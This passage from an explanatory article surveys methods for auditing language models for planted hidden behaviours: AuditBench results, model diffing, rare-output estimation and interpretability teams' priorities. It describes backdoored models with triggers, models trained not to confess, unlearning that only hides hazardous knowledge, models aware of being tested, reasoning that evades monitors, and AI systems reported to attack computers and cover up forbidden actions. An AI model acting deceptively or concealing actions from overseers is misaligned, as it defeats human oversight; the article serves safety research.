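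How the researchers trained a model affected the audits' success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned from good examples not to confess it. The average was 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then with KTO. With those models, nine of the twelve tools made the agent less successful, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

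These results are only weak evidence about what a complete list could do. The autoencoder tool recorded the strongest features at one layer on 50 generic prompts, so it could miss anything that happens only in a special situation. Goodfire had also made the tool's dictionary for the ordinary Llama model, before the hidden behaviours existed. A complete list would have neither limitation, though agents might still fail to understand an entry.

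An auditor can sometimes discover a trigger without guessing it, as happened with the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the helper model got the target to write messages as if it were the user, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that look inside the model helped. Getting the target to write user messages works if training has made it likely to reproduce the trigger, and a careful attacker would try to prevent that.

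In other ways AuditBench is easier than a real audit. An auditor who doesn't know the answer has to work out which of ten guesses is right. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, and none depends on a password.

Real models may also be harder to audit from the outside. One commenter on Nanda's post argues that companies put far more effort into making a model sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. If so, a real model's words would be a worse guide to what it might do, and its activations would be relatively more informative. The KTO results support the point about words, since outside methods lost most of their advantage on the hardest models, but not the point about activations, because methods that use the model's internals also did worse than plain chat on KTO models.

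Newer tools may do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. These descriptions are local, since each is about one activation on one prompt.

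### Comparing a model with its base version

The task is easier if the auditor has an earlier version of the model that is known to be safe. Developers often start with a general base model and finetune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. If the finetuned model does something harmful on a prompt that the base model handles safely, the change in weights must have caused the difference. The auditor can therefore list only what changed.

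The change can be much smaller than the model. To plant their behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix W to a product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA,

where A has 64 rows and B has 64 columns. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights, but A and B together have only about 1 million. More importantly, the change can respond to only 64 properties of the matrix's input, each a weighted sum of its entries. Sixty-four is still a lot to interpret in each of hundreds of matrices, and the second round of training, against confessions, added another change on top.

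In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in its base version. This is possible because finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron has an obvious counterpart. They apply the comparison to three kinds of model:

- models with planted triggers;
- models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task;
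- models that picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

Researchers have identified neurons behind trained behaviours and built auditing methods that find these behaviours from the weights. They also report that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses what neurons already did in the base model. This makes the change easier to interpret, because an analyst can describe those neurons using the base model. It also means a list of changes can't be understood on its own. If finetuning connects an existing detector for Anthropic employees to an existing tendency to praise, the new connection makes sense only to someone who knows what both parts do.

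In a related experiment in the same work, Shone and Dunlap tested methods that developers sometimes use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a hidden trigger. An auditor who only asked the model questions, without looking inside it, could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

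Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler method to compare models. They ran a base model and its finetuned version on random text and recorded the average difference in activations at each of the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the model produced text like the finetuning data, although the random text was unrelated to that data. According to an earlier summary of the work, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, an AI agent given these differences identified the purpose of the finetuning far better than agents that could only question the model.

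The signal was weaker when the finetuning data included unrelated conversations or had fewer examples. The summary suggests that the models had overfitted, so the narrow subject of their finetuning affected how they processed everything. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this could make planted behaviours easier to find than behaviours that develop gradually in ordinary training. If finetuning changed a model's activations only on triggered prompts, the average difference in activations on random text would be zero, even though the weights would differ.

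Other methods compare dictionaries of features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a model before finetuning, then finetuned the dictionary as well to see which features changed. A later tool described by Anthropic can compare models from different developers. It found a feature in one of Meta's Llama models that controls how readily the model claims American superiority, and no equivalent in the Chinese model used for comparison. The tool can't determine whether a developer added such a feature deliberately.

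All these comparisons assume that the auditor has something to compare with, and most also assume that the base model is safe. If a harmful rule is already in the base model, it is in both versions, so the comparison won't reveal it. This is a serious limitation for a new frontier model, because the harmful behaviour could have developed during the original training, before any trusted version existed.

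The comparison works best for someone who downloads a modified copy of a well-known model. Harabor and colleagues note that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from the originals, so the auditor has to determine whether the change does anything besides stop refusals. No efficient method can be guaranteed to work, because of the cryptographic limit on detecting planted behaviours.

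### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An auditor might settle for knowing how likely a harmful output is, without a list of everything the model does. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

Here M is the model, D is a stated distribution of inputs, and C is a test that gives 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. If the probability of a harmful output is 10^−9, a million random inputs from D will almost certainly produce none, and the auditor can't tell 10^−9 from 10^−20.

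Wu and Hilton tested four methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They used single tokens as stand-ins for harmful outputs. The models ranked each of these tokens first on somewhere between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton worked out the true probabilities by running about 4 billion inputs, then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

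Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose the new distribution makes the inputs that produce this output a million times more common. If 100 of 100,000 samples produce the output, the raw frequency is one in a thousand, and dividing by a million gives an estimate of 10^−9.

Such a distribution is hard to find. One method favours tokens that individually raise the score of the rare output. The other changes a prompt one token at a time and can account for how tokens work together. Neither would have any guidance towards the three-token trigger if each token had no effect until the other two were present. Real networks may respond slightly to part of a trigger, which would help.

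The better of the two methods that don't search for inputs, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation just before the output into two parts, a and b, and combines the a from one sample with the b from another. Suppose the rare output requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs once in a thousand samples. Among 10,000 samples there would be about ten of each but probably no sample with both. Combining every a with every b gives about 100 successful pairs out of 100 million, for an estimate of one in a million. This estimate is right if a and b are independent, but the true probability is zero if the unusual values never occur together.

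Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but Wu and Hilton are more interested in methods that don't search, because search can be impossible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate at about 2^−256. An auditor could use estimates of this kind to learn that a model has a trigger without finding the trigger.

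Quadratic logit decomposition can't yet do this. If the neurons that detect a trigger stay off in every sample, the recorded activations and the estimate are the same as they would be without the rule. To detect the rule, a method would have to work out from the weights what those neurons would do if they switched on. ARC, where Wu and Hilton did this research, is aiming for this kind of method. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses methods that don't depend on running the model on particular inputs.

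*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines where the existing methods go wrong. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no example and returns zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error doesn't allow zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know. Quadratic logit decomposition avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, probably because the two parts of an activation are not independent.

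Their method reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with activations typical of ordinary text, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. Nine stages that each keep one activation in ten correspond to a probability of 10^−9. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better kind of error for a safety audit. The new method also starts from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so it could miss an unused trigger in the same way.

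Estimation avoids much of the work of making a list, but the auditor has to specify the harm in advance. Wu and Hilton accept that single-token outputs are unrealistic and suggest more general tests, such as using a second model to check code for bugs. The auditor also has to choose the input distribution. For a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as training, they propose a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input a nonzero probability. A three-token trigger might then have a probability of 10^−15, far below any in their experiments. An estimate also gives a weaker guarantee than a compact proof, which can't overstate a model's accuracy.

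### Positions on listing everything

The case for enumeration is that the alternatives are weak. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, can be discovered only by trial. If people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. A second argument is that a deceptive model could imitate good behaviour perfectly, but faking its internal processes would be much harder.

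Nanda used to accept this second argument and now thinks it holds the two approaches to different standards. Testing a model's behaviour has obvious flaws, but superposition and the errors of current tools are equally fundamental problems. If an auditor finds no sign of deception in a model, Nanda asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Understanding 99% of the model might not be enough. This objection again concerns the coverage premise, which none of the language-model lists so far come close to satisfying.

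Nanda recommends combining interpretability with other imperfect safeguards and accepting that none will be highly reliable, which Nanda tentatively defines as having a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If behavioural tests and internal tools each miss 10% of dangerous models, using both would miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same models. AuditBench offers some evidence that different tools help find different behaviours. Agents with Petri's transcripts identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat. But the agents with transcripts identified an unusual concern for animals in only 37 audits, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents.

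Nanda is less confident about what happens if large numbers of very capable AI systems do the research. They could, for instance, inspect every entry in a feature dictionary, and Goodfire has already used AI agents to study and describe neurons. This extra labour would solve the problem of length and help with judging entries and checking combinations. It can't add features that are missing from the dictionary, though the AI systems might also invent better ways to make one.

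Cammarata is more optimistic but objects to starting from a list of supposed features and trying to extract them all. On this view, researchers should instead study the network's own neurons and circuits, with agents running the experiments.

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from seeking full explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, switched from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Jack Lindsey gave a similar account of Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). That team had mainly aimed to decompose models into understandable components and explain how they interact, but over the past year it has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

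Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these incidents. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't express and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that a complete list is impossible.

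Investigating an incident and monitoring a model both need less coverage than an audit. An investigator already has the prompt that caused the incident, and a monitor examines each prompt as it arrives. If someone uses the three-token trigger, the tokens are in the prompt and the neurons that detect them are active, so the monitor doesn't have to search 10^15 possibilities. But it must recognize the activity as dangerous in time to stop the output, and it can't show before release that the model is safe.
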